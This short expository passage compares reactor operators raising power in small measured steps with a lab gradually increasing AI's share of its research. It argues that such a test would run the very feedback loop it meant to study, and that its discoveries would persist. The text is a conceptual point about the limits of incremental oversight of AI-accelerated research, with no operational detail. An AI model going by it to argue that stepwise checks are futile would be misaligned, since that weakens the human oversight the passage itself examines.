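Reactor operators can begin at very low power, where heating has almost no effect on the reaction, and raise the power in steps while they measure the feedback. A lab could increase AI's share of the research gradually and measure the result before each further increase. But the test would run the same feedback loop the lab was trying to understand, and any discoveries made during the test would remain afterward.
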